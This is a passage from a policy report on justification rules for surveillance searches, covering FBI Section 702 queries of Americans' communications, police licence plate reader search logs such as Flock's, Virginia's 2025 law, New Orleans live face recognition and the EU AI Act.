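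A "U.S. person query" is a search of this material using a term likely to identify an American, such as a name, phone number or email address. No judge approves individual searches, but each one must pass a three-part legal test. The employee must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving unnecessary material.

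The fullest account of the rules is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Office of the Inspector General. The office is the internal watchdog of the Department of Justice (DOJ), which includes the FBI. Its investigators interviewed 26 people and studied court opinions and audits. They relied on the findings of lawyers in the DOJ's National Security Division, who audit FBI searches and report violations to the court, rather than judging individual searches themselves.

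### From no reasons to a lawyer's approval

Before 2019, FBI staff did not have to write down why they were searching for an American's communications. The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Counterterrorism Center already required a written reason. In October 2018, the court ruled that the FBI had run so many unjustified searches that its procedures violated the law and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Independent lawyers advising the court proposed requiring staff to write a reason before reading the results. The court thought this would give auditors something to check and make staff consider the legal test.

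The FBI introduced the requirement in 2019. The software prompted employees to label each search term as identifying an American, presumably identifying one, or neither. If an employee chose either of the first two labels, the software ran the search but hid the contents of any messages until the employee gave a reason. Employees could type a reason or pick from a menu of common ones, such as that the person was the subject of an open investigation or was in contact with a surveillance target.

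The new rule did not stop mass violations. In 2020 and 2021, auditors reported that FBI staff had searched, without a proper basis, for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, people suspected of joining the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Part of the problem was the "batch job", which let staff search for thousands of names at once under a single justification. One reason covered all 19,000 donors, so the requirement added almost no work per name. FBI systems also searched the Section 702 material by default, so employees who looked up a name in a general database often searched the intercepted messages too, without knowing it.

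In September 2021 the court called the FBI's problems "substantial and persistent". It doubted that choosing a preset reason from a menu met the procedures' requirement for a written statement of facts. That autumn the FBI began requiring staff to type the specific facts behind each search.

FBI staff typed their reasons for a search after it had run, and auditors later found several cases in which employees had used workarounds to read the messages without entering a reason. In September 2023 the FBI changed its systems so that a search would not run until the employee had typed a reason.

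The final version came with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which took effect on 20 April 2024. Before searching for an American, an employee must now get approval from an FBI supervisor or lawyer, unless the search could help prevent death or serious injury. The FBI has accepted approval only from lawyers. The employee fills in an approval form, then enters the written reason, the lawyer's name and the date of approval into the search system. The law also required the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI labels as a search for an American.

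The table lists these versions with the number of searches the FBI reported and the share of reviewed searches that failed the legal test. Each year runs from December of the previous year through November.

| Year | Reason required in searches for Americans | Reported searches | Reviewed searches that failed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Menu or free text, before reading messages | 852,894 | No comparable figure |
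| 2021 | Same, then free text only from autumn | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | Free text, before reading messages | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | Free text, before searching from September | 57,094 | Under 1% |
| 2024 | Free text before searching, with a lawyer's approval from April | 5,518 | Under 1% |
| 2025 | Same | 7,413 | No separate figure |

The failure rates for 2021, 2022 and 2024 come from the Inspector General, and the 2024 rate covers the year beginning 20 April 2024. The 2023 rate comes from the Justice Department's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate*. The 2025 count comes from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a summary by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

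### Did staff make better searches?

The National Security Division's lawyers believed that written reasons had helped lower the failure rate by making staff think through the legal test before each search, and the Inspector General agreed. But the FBI had introduced so many reforms at once that the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of any single one.

The most important of the other reforms came in June and August 2021, when the FBI changed its two main search systems to leave out Section 702 material unless the employee chose to include it. Employees did not have to explain that choice, and the change ended most accidental searches. Suppose that 94 of 1,000 searches failed the legal test, and that 70 of the 94 were accidents. If the new default prevented all 70 accidents and nothing else changed, 24 of the remaining 930 searches would fail. The failure rate would drop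 from 9.4% to 2.6% without anyone thinking harder about a search.

In June 2021 the FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batch jobs of 100 searches or more, and in November the division issued detailed guidance on the legal test. The FBI's internal auditors judged that 82% of sampled searches passed the test between April 2020 and March 2021, and 96% between July 2021 and March 2022. The free-text requirement began partway through the second period, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the new default, the batch approvals and the guidance.

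According to the Justice Department, more than 99% of the searches that auditors reviewed from 2023 met the legal test. For most of that year, staff did not yet have to write the reason before searching, and they did not need a lawyer's approval for every search for an American until after 2023. These two later versions of the rule therefore had little room to improve compliance.

Searches for foreigners provide a rough comparison, because staff do not usually have to write a reason or get approval for them. Between April 2024 and January 2025 the division reviewed 10,667 searches that staff had labelled as being for foreigners and found that 149 broke a rule. Of these, 64 were searches for Americans with the wrong label. The other 85 were 0.8% of the searches reviewed, and half of them came from one employee who was looking for spam to mark as irrelevant. Of the 9,089 searches labelled as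 being for Americans in the year from April 2024, 68 (0.7%) failed the legal test.

The similar rates could mean that written reasons and lawyers add little to what training, auditing and the new default already achieve. But searches for foreigners are probably easier to justify, because the law exists to collect foreigners' messages, so searches for Americans might fail more often without the extra steps. Staff may also carry habits from one kind of search to the other, as officers may have done in the body camera trials.

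Most of the 68 failures were slips. In 37 cases the employee mistyped the search term, which counts as a failure because no facts support a search for the wrong term. In 13, the employee left out a limit, such as restricting the search to one type of case, or searched too broadly in some other way. Only 18 searches, about one in 500, lacked enough facts to justify them. By contrast, auditors traced tens of thousands of violations between 2019 and 2021 to batch jobs. Since September 2023, when the FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for every batch, they have found only two searches in batch jobs that failed the legal test.

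These figures depend partly on the reasons staff give, because auditors read those reasons to decide whether a search was justified. Staff who learned to write better reasons could therefore appear to be making better searches. Auditors can partly guard against this by comparing the search with the approval form and asking the employee for more evidence.

That protection may matter more as software begins to help write the reasons for searches, because a reason worded with software's help would be weaker evidence of what the employee was thinking. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing has developed a "Query Assistant", due to launch in August 2025, that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and explains why. Its developers were also exploring machine learning to help staff write reasons that comply with the rules.

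### Why the number of searches fell

2021 is a poor baseline. The FBI reported 2.1 million more searches that year than in 2020, and the Inspector General attributed the vast majority of the increase to batch jobs in a single investigation into attempts by foreign hackers to break into American infrastructure. The number of searches in 2022 was 96% lower than in 2021 and 86% lower than in 2020.

The FBI has also changed how it counts searches. It first reported up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article in favour of requiring warrants. The newer method counts a search term once even if staff use it repeatedly, which gives 2,964,643 for 2021 and 119,383 for 2022. The table uses only the newer figures, so the change in counting does not explain the fall. Comparing 3.4 million with 5,518 mixes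 the two methods and overstates the fall.

The switch to opt-in searching explains much of the fall in searches between 2021 and 2022. The number dropped as soon as the FBI made the change, before staff had to type their reasons. In April 2022, after comparing three-month periods before and after the switch, the court called the new default "the only apparent explanation" for the decline. Many of the earlier searches had been accidental, so the number fell mainly because staff stopped running searches they had never meant to run. A justification rule would not explain that, although it might have made some employees reluctant to choose the Section 702 option.

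The next large fall, of 90% between 2023 and 2024, is harder to explain. Most of it must have happened before the April 2024 law, although the Inspector General described it as a decline that continued after the law. At its average 2023 rate, the FBI would have run about 22,000 searches between 1 December 2023 and 20 April 2024, but it reported only 5,518 for the whole year. Even if staff had run all 5,518 before the law took effect, their daily rate in those months would have been only a quarter of the 2023 average. The requirement for a lawyer's approval therefore cannot have caused most of the fall.

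The FBI's 2023 changes are better candidates for explaining the fall in searches. In June it introduced escalating penalties for negligent searches. In September it began requiring staff to write the reason before searching, extended lawyers' approval to batch jobs of any size, and removed Section 702 material from its general search system. Approved batch jobs had already dropped from 33 in the spring to 11 in the summer, and they fell to one in the autumn. The sequence suggests that the penalties and batch limits mattered, but separating their effect from that of writing the reason first would require monthly counts of all searches.

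The count then rose by 34% between 2024 and 2025, although the rules had not changed. ODNI reported that the share of searches that returned any Section 702 material dropped from 38% to 28%. That implies about 2,100 successful searches in each year, so the additional 1,900 or so searches appear to have found nothing. After New York's 2013 order, by contrast, officers made fewer stops and found about the same number of weapons. An unsuccessful search may still be useful, for instance if it rules out a link to a foreign spy, and staff may have regained the confidence to make such checks. Still, the hit rate fell even though a lawyer approved each search.

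### Searches that escaped the rule

Employees decide whether to label a search term as identifying an American. If they fail to apply the label when they should, they do not have to write a reason or ask a lawyer, and the search falls outside the automatic audit. In 2021 auditors found more than 60,000 searches with the wrong label, and in over 90% of them staff had failed to label the term as an American's. Many of the mislabeled searches came from large batch jobs. Doctors in the antibiotic trials could similarly avoid the prompt, because the diagnosis they entered determined whether it appeared.

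At least one employee searched for an American but deliberately labeled the term as a foreigner's to see the results without writing a reason. The search met the legal test, so the employee could have given an adequate reason and was avoiding only the work of writing it. In the simple model of an operator's decision, an operator may leave even a use that a reviewer would accept unrecorded if the burden of writing, w, is greater than the expected penalty for hiding it. The FBI suspended the employee's access until they completed further training.

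This happened before September 2023, but requiring the reason before the search would not have prevented it, because the software still relies on the employee's label. Auditors found the 64 mislabelled searches from 2024 and early 2025 in reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division, each covering two to three months. At that rate, those offices alone would mislabel roughly 250 to 400 searches for Americans a year. The estimate is rough because one employee working from outdated guidance made more than half of the mislabelled searches.

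The FBI had not classed its main system's "advanced filter function" as a search, so staff also used it without following the rule. After pulling up a surveillance target's communications, an employee could select anyone who had been in contact with the target, including an American, and read that person's messages. The system did not record these selections or require a reason or approval.

The division's lawyers could not find uses of the filter in the logs because the system did not record them. The lawyers had no access of their own to the system, but sometimes watched FBI staff use it during visits and training. They learned of the filter in about August 2024 and eventually concluded that using it counted as a search under the law. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year with recording and the usual prompts.

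The counts for 2024 and 2025 are therefore incomplete by an unknown amount. An article in Just Security argued that neither the number of searches nor the compliance rate for those years can be known. However, in the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), staff of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged the privacy risk to be minimal, because the filter mostly showed messages that the employee's first search had already found.

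Their argument is reasonable on privacy, but it does not make the statistics reliable. An employee could search for a foreigner's account, which required no written reason, and then use the filter to pick out one American's messages, a choice the rule was meant to make employees explain. There is no evidence that staff used the filter to avoid writing reasons, but the official counts would look the same if they had.

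The FBI's statements about the purpose of searches have also been unreliable. Under a 2018 law, it needed a court order to read the results of certain searches made to find evidence of a crime rather than foreign intelligence. It never applied for one. The government reported that FBI staff had run no such searches for Americans in one three-month period, which the court wrote in 2021 "strains credulity". Since April 2024 the law has banned almost all searches of this kind, and the software blocks an employee who selects that purpose from the menu. Auditors have reported no improper searches of this kind since. The block works only if employees state their purpose honestly, although auditors can look for signs that they haven't.

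### Searches that staff may have avoided

Some FBI and Justice Department officials told the Inspector General they were very worried about the fall in searches, because staff might be missing threats. They suggested three causes: having to write a reason and complete a long approval form, "audit fatigue" from repeated questions by two sets of auditors, and fear of discipline. Witnesses said some colleagues had decided "the juice is not worth the squeeze". Others had heard staff call the penalties "FISA jail", after the surveillance law.

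The evidence for a chilling effect is weak. None of the witnesses who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so, only that they had heard of colleagues who were. Neither the FBI, the division nor the Inspector General had analysed why the number of searches fell. The Inspector General gave no example of a threat the FBI missed because someone avoided a search.

A careful employee has little reason to fear the official penalties. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases under its new disciplinary procedure and found negligence in only six. It referred another employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct, over searches concerning members of the media. But the FBI can suspend an employee's access while it decides a case, and some employees waited months for a decision. An employee who expects to lose access while waiting for a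 decision could reasonably avoid a search, even if the FBI would almost certainly clear them.

Review is also far more extensive than in the New York Police Department. Two teams from outside the employee's chain of command now check every recorded search for an American. In the simple model, p equals 1, so an error is almost certain to come to light and even a small chance of one can matter. At the FBI, a mistyped name leads to a report to the court, though it would probably go unnoticed under a rule with little review.

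Since June 2023, one mid-sized field office has gone further, requiring written reasons and lawyers' approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners. Staff there told investigators that they appreciated the "top cover" and having a record of their reasons from the time. The bail recommendation may have given Kentucky's judges similar cover. For some operators, a justification rule therefore makes using a power less risky. The Inspector General spoke to only a few people from the field office, so their view may not be typical.

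The most sensitive searches, including those for politicians, political organisations and journalists, need approval from the FBI's deputy director, the bureau's second-highest official. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, sometimes asked staff to narrow a request, and turned down several because the searches would look bad or a less intrusive method was available. Other requests were pending for weeks or months.

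The FBI records the requests the deputy director approves but not those he refuses. An auditor sees only successful justifications and cannot tell whether the refusals were consistent or whether they blocked useful work. The Inspector General recommended recording every request and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI replied that tracking refusals would take resources without improving privacy.

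Even this level of approval depends on someone acting on what the form contains. In one case, an employee correctly marked seven searches as concerning the media and needing the deputy director's approval. The reviewing lawyer approved them without reminding the employee to get the deputy director's approval, and the employee ran the searches without it. Sensitive searches have since increased, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

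To measure whether staff are being deterred from justified searches, auditors could take a random sample of open national security investigations and ask lawyers which searches the facts would have justified. They could then check how many of those searches staff had run, and run the rest to see what they would have found. Current audits examine only searches that took place, so they can find improper searches but not justified ones that staff never ran.

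### Congress and the court in 2026

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed the programme for another year, but its opinion is still secret. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the judge had objected to tools that help analysts process the raw messages. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that supports a warrant requirement, summarised press reports that the FBI had been using a second filter, similar to the one it switched off, without following the 2024 rules. The Justice Department had apparently accepted this, and the NSA and the CIA reportedly had similar tools. If the reports are right, the 2025 count omits more searches than the government has acknowledged, and some of the 34% rise could come from better recording of searches in one tool while those in another went unrecorded.

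Senator Ron Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues on 3 June that the opinion "describes serious abuses" that affect Americans' rights, and set out the details in a classified letter. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government missed a legal deadline in September for publishing the opinion. The government had still not published it on 29 October, when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused it of hiding misconduct.

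Congress let Section 702 expire in June. Sledge (2026) explained in November, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met, possibly through the annual defence bill, while Wyden and other critics wanted major changes first.

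The legal duty to audit every search for an American was due to end even earlier, on 20 April 2026 at the latest. The Inspector General had recommended that the National Security Division keep checking all of them after that, and the FBI said it would continue working with the division to do so. The FBI's own audit team may be less able to help, because its national security unit had three employees and three contractors, and the contract was due to run out in 2026.

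The main reform proposal would require a warrant or similar court order before the FBI reads an American's messages. The House rejected it by a single vote in 2024. Supporters argue in Just Security that it would also reduce the chilling effect on searches, because an employee with a weak case would risk only a judge's refusal, not discipline. In the simple model, this would reduce the penalty s to almost nothing.

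The government's main objection to requiring warrants has been that courts could not handle so many applications, but the lower number of searches weakens that objection. Most of the proposals would let staff check whether any messages exist before they apply. Only 28% of searches in 2025 found any material, which would mean about 2,100 applications. But an application to a judge would probably take longer to prepare than the lawyer's approval form, which some staff reportedly already find too much trouble. A warrant requirement could therefore remove the fear of discipline but still discourage useful searches.

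## Licence plate and face recognition searches by police

A police officer who wants to see where an American's car has been usually needs only a login and an entry in a box marked "reason", whereas FBI employees need a lawyer's approval before they search intercepted messages for an American. The box is a justification rule attached directly to an AI system, and officers have filled it in many millions of times. Plenty of evidence shows what they write, but there is much less on whether writing it changes which cars they look up.

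### How a plate reader network works

A licence plate reader is a camera, beside the road or on a police car, whose software reads each passing vehicle's plate and stores it with the time and place. Systems from Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, also record each vehicle's make, model, colour and distinguishing features. Flock has more than 120,000 cameras, which record about 20 billion scans a month for roughly 7,000 police agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

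Police get information from such a network in two ways. The software can compare each passing plate with a list of stolen cars and wanted people, and send an alert when it finds a match. An officer can also search the stored sightings for a plate, or for a description such as a dark pick-up truck, to see where the vehicle has been. The reason box applies only to searches, because alerts are sent without an officer deciding to look.

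The officer chooses whether to search the agency's own cameras, those across the state or a national pool. About 75% of Flock Safety's police customers share their data nationally, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. Until recently, Flock copied the officer's name, the plate and the stated reason into the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. Flock told New Mexico's legislature in slides that each search needs a reason or a case number and that the log entry stays available indefinitely.

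Flock's search form is in some respects a stronger design than New York's stop form. The officer has to write a reason before seeing any results, the software will not search without an entry, and outsiders can get a copy. But the form accepted almost any entry, and each agency decided how to handle bad ones. In October 2025 Senator Wyden's office said Flock had confirmed that it did not require a case-specific reason or block generic ones such as "crime".

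### What officers typed

One national log covers 11.4 million searches over six months. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave the main figures in the Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025). Officers typed only "investigation" as the reason for about 14.5% of the searches (roughly 1.65 million) and only a dot for 22,743 (0.2%).

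Entering "investigation" as the reason for a search is a bigger problem than entering a dot, though less embarrassing. The word fits nearly any search, proper or not, so software can't sensibly reject it as it easily can a dot.

Local logs look similar. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) reports that the three most common entries in Norfolk, Virginia, were "cj", "stolen" and "inv", which together accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. (ALPR stands for automated licence plate reader.) The institute, which is suing the city over its cameras, also found that one officer had repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

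The sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, ran more than 6,700 searches between January 2024 and July 2025 with only "investigation" or a variant as the reason, and another 806 with only the letter "f". A spokesman would not explain "f" and several other entries because some of the investigations were still active. He said deputies also had to document their searches in case reports, and that no one in the department had ever needed discipline or retraining over the system. The case reports may justify these searches, but someone who has only the log can't check. The column for case numbers was blank in the version the newspaper received.

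The city council in Austin, Texas, set strict limits on licence plate cameras, and the police audited their own use every quarter, but a year of audits produced no lasting improvement. According to an assistant police chief's email obtained by the Austin Chronicle, the share of searches with no case number and no clear reason was over 20% in the second quarter of 2024, 11% and 16% in the next two quarters, and over 20% again in the first quarter of 2025.

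Austin's Office of the City Auditor had already noticed missing entries in the search log, but its report, *APD License Plate Reader* (2025), gave no figure for them. The auditors wrote that department policy required a case number for each search, but the assistant chief wrote that it did not. Given that disagreement, officers may well have been confused about the rule too. When police reviewers had time, they asked officers to correct bad entries, which improves the log but comes too late to affect the search.

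Two smaller procedures in Austin let a reviewer refuse requests. Officers who wanted to add a plate to the department's own alert list had to submit a form justifying it, and the department approved 20 of 27 requests. Other agencies that wanted Austin's data had to explain in writing how they would use it, and only three completed the process. Police staff told the auditors that others had been unwilling or unable to do so, and the auditors thought this was probably because of the documentation required and because Austin kept sightings for only seven days. So having to justify a request probably prevented some uses, but nobody recorded how many agencies gave up or whether they had good cases.

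### Virginia's law

Since 1 July 2025, the Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* has required police to enter the specific purpose, the type of offence under investigation and a call or case number before they can search plate data. They may search only for a criminal investigation with reasonable suspicion that a crime took place, or to find people who are missing, endangered or connected with human trafficking. Each agency must audit its use of the system at least every 30 days and report the number of searches, with their purposes and offence types, to the state police every year.

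Anyone who deliberately searches for a purpose the law does not allow commits a misdemeanour, but there is no penalty for merely giving a vague reason. Prosecutors may not use evidence that police obtained by breaking the rules on searches. In principle, a defence lawyer could argue that a search with "123" as its purpose broke those rules, and ask a court to exclude the resulting evidence. The risk of losing evidence could matter more to a detective than a reprimand from a supervisor.

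VCIJ at WHRO, an investigative journalism centre, reviewed 200,000 searches by nearly 150 Virginia agencies from the law's first months, July to October 2025. Its article *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear* reports that officers often typed abbreviations such as "CJ", "T" or "TA", or a single word such as "shooting". More than 1,800 entries were some version of "suspicious" or "suspect".

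Early on the day the law took effect, for example, a driver who had run out of fuel in Norfolk called 911 for help. The driver had an outstanding warrant and sped away when officers arrived, injuring one of them. Police then ran nearly 900 searches for the car's plate. The reasons they gave included "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer), "wanted", "stolen", "criminal", "suspicious", "NPD", "inv" and "123".

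The searches had a proper purpose, and police caught the driver in a neighbouring city. Police could have entered the same accurate reason for all 900 searches. A reviewer who saw "123" as the reason would have had to reconstruct the night's events to learn that the search was legitimate, and one who saw "stolen" might have looked for a car theft that does not appear in the police account.

Brad Lehmann, a criminologist at Virginia Commonwealth University, suggested that the vague wording may come from poor training, shortcuts on paperwork or unfamiliarity with a new reporting system. Officers in the Norfolk chase were in a hurry, and the law had taken effect only a few hours earlier. If unfamiliarity was the main cause, uninformative reasons should have become rarer over the following months, but if it was haste, a longer form might just produce more entries like "123".

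A sheriff's deputy in Northampton County ran more than 500 searches on over 100 plates, giving the reasons "suspicious activity" and "suspicious vehicle". The sheriff agreed that these reasons were too general but said the searches were legitimate. He explained that the deputy worked in a unit that often handled drug cases and might have been checking cars that kept visiting a suspected dealer's house. This may well be true, but the deputy did not record the facts needed to judge whether those visits created reasonable suspicion. The sheriff's office audits searches every month and has never referred a deputy for an internal investigation.

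Virginia State Police's *Automated License Plate Reader Reporting Requirements* (2025) has since limited agencies' reports to fixed lists of seven purposes and 31 offence types. The purposes include "Other Criminal Investigation" and the offence types include "All Other Offenses", so an agency can report accurately and still disclose almost nothing.

The law also exempts search logs from public records requests, which limits who can read the original entries. The VCIJ reporters used Mecklenburg County records obtained through MuckRock, a nonprofit newsroom. Official oversight has been incomplete too. Almost a third of the agencies that the state crime commission surveyed did not answer its questions about compliance, according to Augusta Free Press' *Virginia police not following new law for use of Flock, ALPR cameras*. Twenty of the 159 agencies that reported using plate readers still gave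 out-of-state police access to their data, which the law forbids.

### Did officers search less?

Nobody knows whether Virginia's officers run fewer searches because of the law. Agencies had to start collecting data for the state only on 1 January 2026, six months after the law took effect, according to Virginia State Police's *CJIS Newsletter January 2026* (2026). No statewide count exists from before the law for comparison. State police expect to have enough data to study trends in about three to five years, but all of it will come from the period after the law took effect.

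The software logs could fill part of the gap. Norfolk's 230,000 searches average about 9,600 a month, and monthly figures from before and after July 2025 would allow an interrupted time series analysis. But the law requires agencies to delete search logs after two years, except those they need for a case. If agencies apply this to older logs, they will delete the last entries from before the law by July 2027.

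The number of searches is also a crude measure. The 900 searches in the Norfolk chase came from one decision to find one car, and a few nights like that could hide a change in officers' habits. The number of different plates searched would be a better measure, and the logs contain it. Agencies must also report details of everyone charged as a result of a search, so the state could eventually calculate a rough hit rate.

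### Misuse that the logs exposed

Search logs can be useful even when the reasons officers enter are empty. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an officer with looking up a woman he was dating and her ex-boyfriend more than 170 times in about two months, according to The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance*. He pleaded not guilty. In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters noticed odd patterns in a department's audit data, and police later arrested a deputy for allegedly searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. The Institute for Justice's database, which includes both misuse by police and wrongful stops, had 279 incidents. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that such cases show that the logs work, because the logs helped to find officers who had abused their power.

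The most useful evidence in these cases was the login, the plate and the time, which the software records automatically. Three hundred searches for one woman's car would look strange whatever reason the deputy typed. These cases therefore support keeping logs, but they are weak evidence for requiring officers to give reasons for their searches.

The login recorded for a search may also not identify the person behind it. The Institute for Justice lists an Indianapolis officer who allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, and a Georgia deputy who ran ten searches for a co-worker who lacked access. In some towns the police chief is in charge of the log. One Georgia chief faced charges after searching for his ex-girlfriend's plate hundreds of times.

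Typed reasons are more useful against misuse when officers see nothing wrong with their purpose and write it down. Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) describes an audit by the Californian city's own police, who found that outside agencies had searched Berkeley's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the federal immigration and border agencies. A Texas officer typed "had an abortion, search for female". School police in Buford, Georgia, gave checking whether pupils lived in the district as the reason for more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026, more than half of their total, according to EFF. Writing the reason down did not restrain these searches, which the school system defended and which had grown to three-quarters of the total by early 2026.

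EFF also found that more than 80 agencies had given ethnic slurs or other terms for Romani people as the reason for searches, often without mentioning a crime. These searches covered cameras belonging to thousands of departments, none of which appeared to have objected.

The volume of searches helps explain why. If the 11.4 million searches came from about 5,000 agencies, each agency averaged around 380 a month. A supervisor who spent 30 seconds on each entry could read a month's entries in just over three hours, although it would take 80 hours at a busy department such as Norfolk's. But outside agencies commonly search a single city's cameras hundreds of thousands of times a month, and reading 300,000 entries at the same pace would take 2,500 hours.

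When outsiders read the entries, officers may learn to reveal less in them. The ACLU quotes a text from an officer who had lost access to a colleague's account after someone typed "immigration" into the search box, which may have drawn "undue attention". EFF asked three departments about their entries, and none promised to search less. Asked about the Romani entries, Sacramento's police said they had reminded staff to be careful about how they documented their reasons, and an Irvine representative suggested that officers could "use a case number or use a different term". The police in Delhi Township, Ohio, who were asked about searches on pupils' addresses, promised to change how they recorded them.

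The official reason for a search can change once the original one causes trouble. 404 Media reported that the Texas sheriff's office later recorded the purpose of the abortion-related search as finding out which city the woman and her children might be in. If the officer had typed that at the time, the search would probably have attracted no attention.

This makes a clean audit hard to interpret. Tempe, Arizona, audited its searches every month and found no misuse, but ended its contract with Flock in August 2026. The mayor told Fortune (2026) that the cameras had helped police but that "the risk of misuse is too great".

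### Changing the box

Flock has repeatedly changed what officers must enter.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Agencies can choose to require a case number for every search |
| December 2025 | Officers must pick an offence type from a menu; typing a reason becomes optional unless they pick "Other" or their agency requires it |
| April 2026 | Agencies can turn on software that flags unusual patterns of searching |
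| August 2026 | Flock announces that case numbers and the automatic review will become compulsory |
| By the end of 2026 | Officers must enter a case number, except in emergencies |

Flock's offense-type menu uses the FBI's crime-reporting categories. In *Offense Type Dropdown*, Thomas (2025) presented it on Flock's behalf as a way to make audits more consistent without slowing officers down. The FBI, by contrast, had switched its own searches from a menu to free text.

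A menu stops officers from entering a dot as their only reason, but it does not ensure that the reason is true. EFF's logs contain entries such as "LMAO" and "idk" from about 2023 into 2026, after the menu was introduced, and many officers pick "Other", according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026). Another entry from the logs is the title of Collins (2026), *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone’*. Officers who pick "Other" have to type something, so frivolous text can still appear there. An officer who wants to avoid typing can pick "burglary" at random, which is worse for a reviewer than "idk" because it looks legitimate and gives the reviewer no reason to question it.

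Nobody has published the share of empty or false reasons before and after the menu of offence types was introduced, so its effect is unknown. The share of searches with no offence type must have fallen to almost nothing, because the software will not run a search without one, but this would have happened even if officers had kept making the same searches.

Outside reviewers may also have lost information. In an email about the new menu, Flock Safety (2025) said that the logs it sends to other agencies would no longer include the officer's name, the plate or the typed reason, to protect investigations and officers. But Flock publicly announced that week that these logs would include the typed reasons. If the email is right, a neighbouring department could no longer see an entry like "ICE", or notice that someone had looked up the same plate 300 times. Agencies can also remove reasons and case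 numbers from the records they release to the public, according to a Flock Safety post about the change.

Case numbers could be a bigger improvement, because the officer's own department can check them. Software could compare each search with the case file and flag any plate unconnected to it, which isn't possible when the only reason given is "investigation" or "burglary". The ACLU objects that officers can enter a false number and that the public can't see the files, so the benefit depends on whether departments check them. Departments would also need to count how often officers claim an emergency. TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026) reports that Flock leaves customers to decide whether a search was justified and keeps no overall count of confirmed misuse.

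The automatic review checks search behaviour instead of stated reasons, flagging repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night. Flock says it has identified several cases of misuse, some of which led to arrests. The review makes it more likely that an officer who stalks someone will be noticed, but would do little to detect a single improper search made in the afternoon with a plausible offence attached. Flock will not publish the criteria, arguing that doing so would help officers avoid detection, so outsiders can't estimate how much misuse the review misses.

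Agencies that turned on the case number requirement did so at different times after July 2025. Flock could therefore use its own logs to estimate the effect with a difference-in-differences design, but only until the requirement becomes universal.

### Live face recognition in New Orleans

Flock's logs capture nearly every search because police run them on Flock's system. Police can also get results from a system that someone else runs, as they did in New Orleans. In 2022 the city passed an ordinance that limited police use of face recognition and required the department to report each use. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (May 2025) reported that officers had relied on live face recognition for two years.

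The alerts came from Project NOLA, a nonprofit with more than 200 cameras. It kept the list of wanted people and monitored the footage from an office on the University of New Orleans campus, according to Bolts. When the software matched a passer-by to someone on the list, police received an alert. The ACLU said officials had never disclosed the arrangement in the reports the ordinance required. Police paused the alerts in April 2025, after the Post began asking questions, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025).

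Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the ordinance allowed some face recognition, but not live face recognition from a third party. If so, these uses were unlawful as well as unrecorded. The arrangement also resembles a workaround, because a private group did the searching and the police received what looked like a tip. Anyone who read only the official reports would have thought the department used the technology much less than it did.

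Officers receive face recognition alerts, like plate alerts, without requesting them, so the duty to explain could apply to what they do next. Austin police had to file a form for each stop they made because of a plate alert, and the city's auditors read all 286 forms from the trial's first three quarters. They found no unjustified stops, although they relied largely on officers' own accounts. In New Orleans, where Project NOLA ran the cameras, a similar form for each stop or arrest that followed a face match would still have left a record.

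Within weeks of the discovery, the council was considering looser restrictions rather than simply enforcing the city's existing rule, according to The Washington Post's *New Orleans pushes to legalize police use of ‘facial surveillance’* (2025). Agaro (2025) wrote in *Project Dystopia* in July that the proposed ordinance would authorise continued use of the live system.

### The European Union's AI Act

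The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for live face recognition and for searches of recorded images. It also covers other biometric identification, but not number plates.

Police may identify people live in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, based on a reasoned request. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. They must also report each use to the national data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the act. These rules have applied since 2 February 2025. The act's definition of law enforcement includes work that others do on behalf of the police, so a European force would find it harder to leave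 a network like Project NOLA's out of its records.

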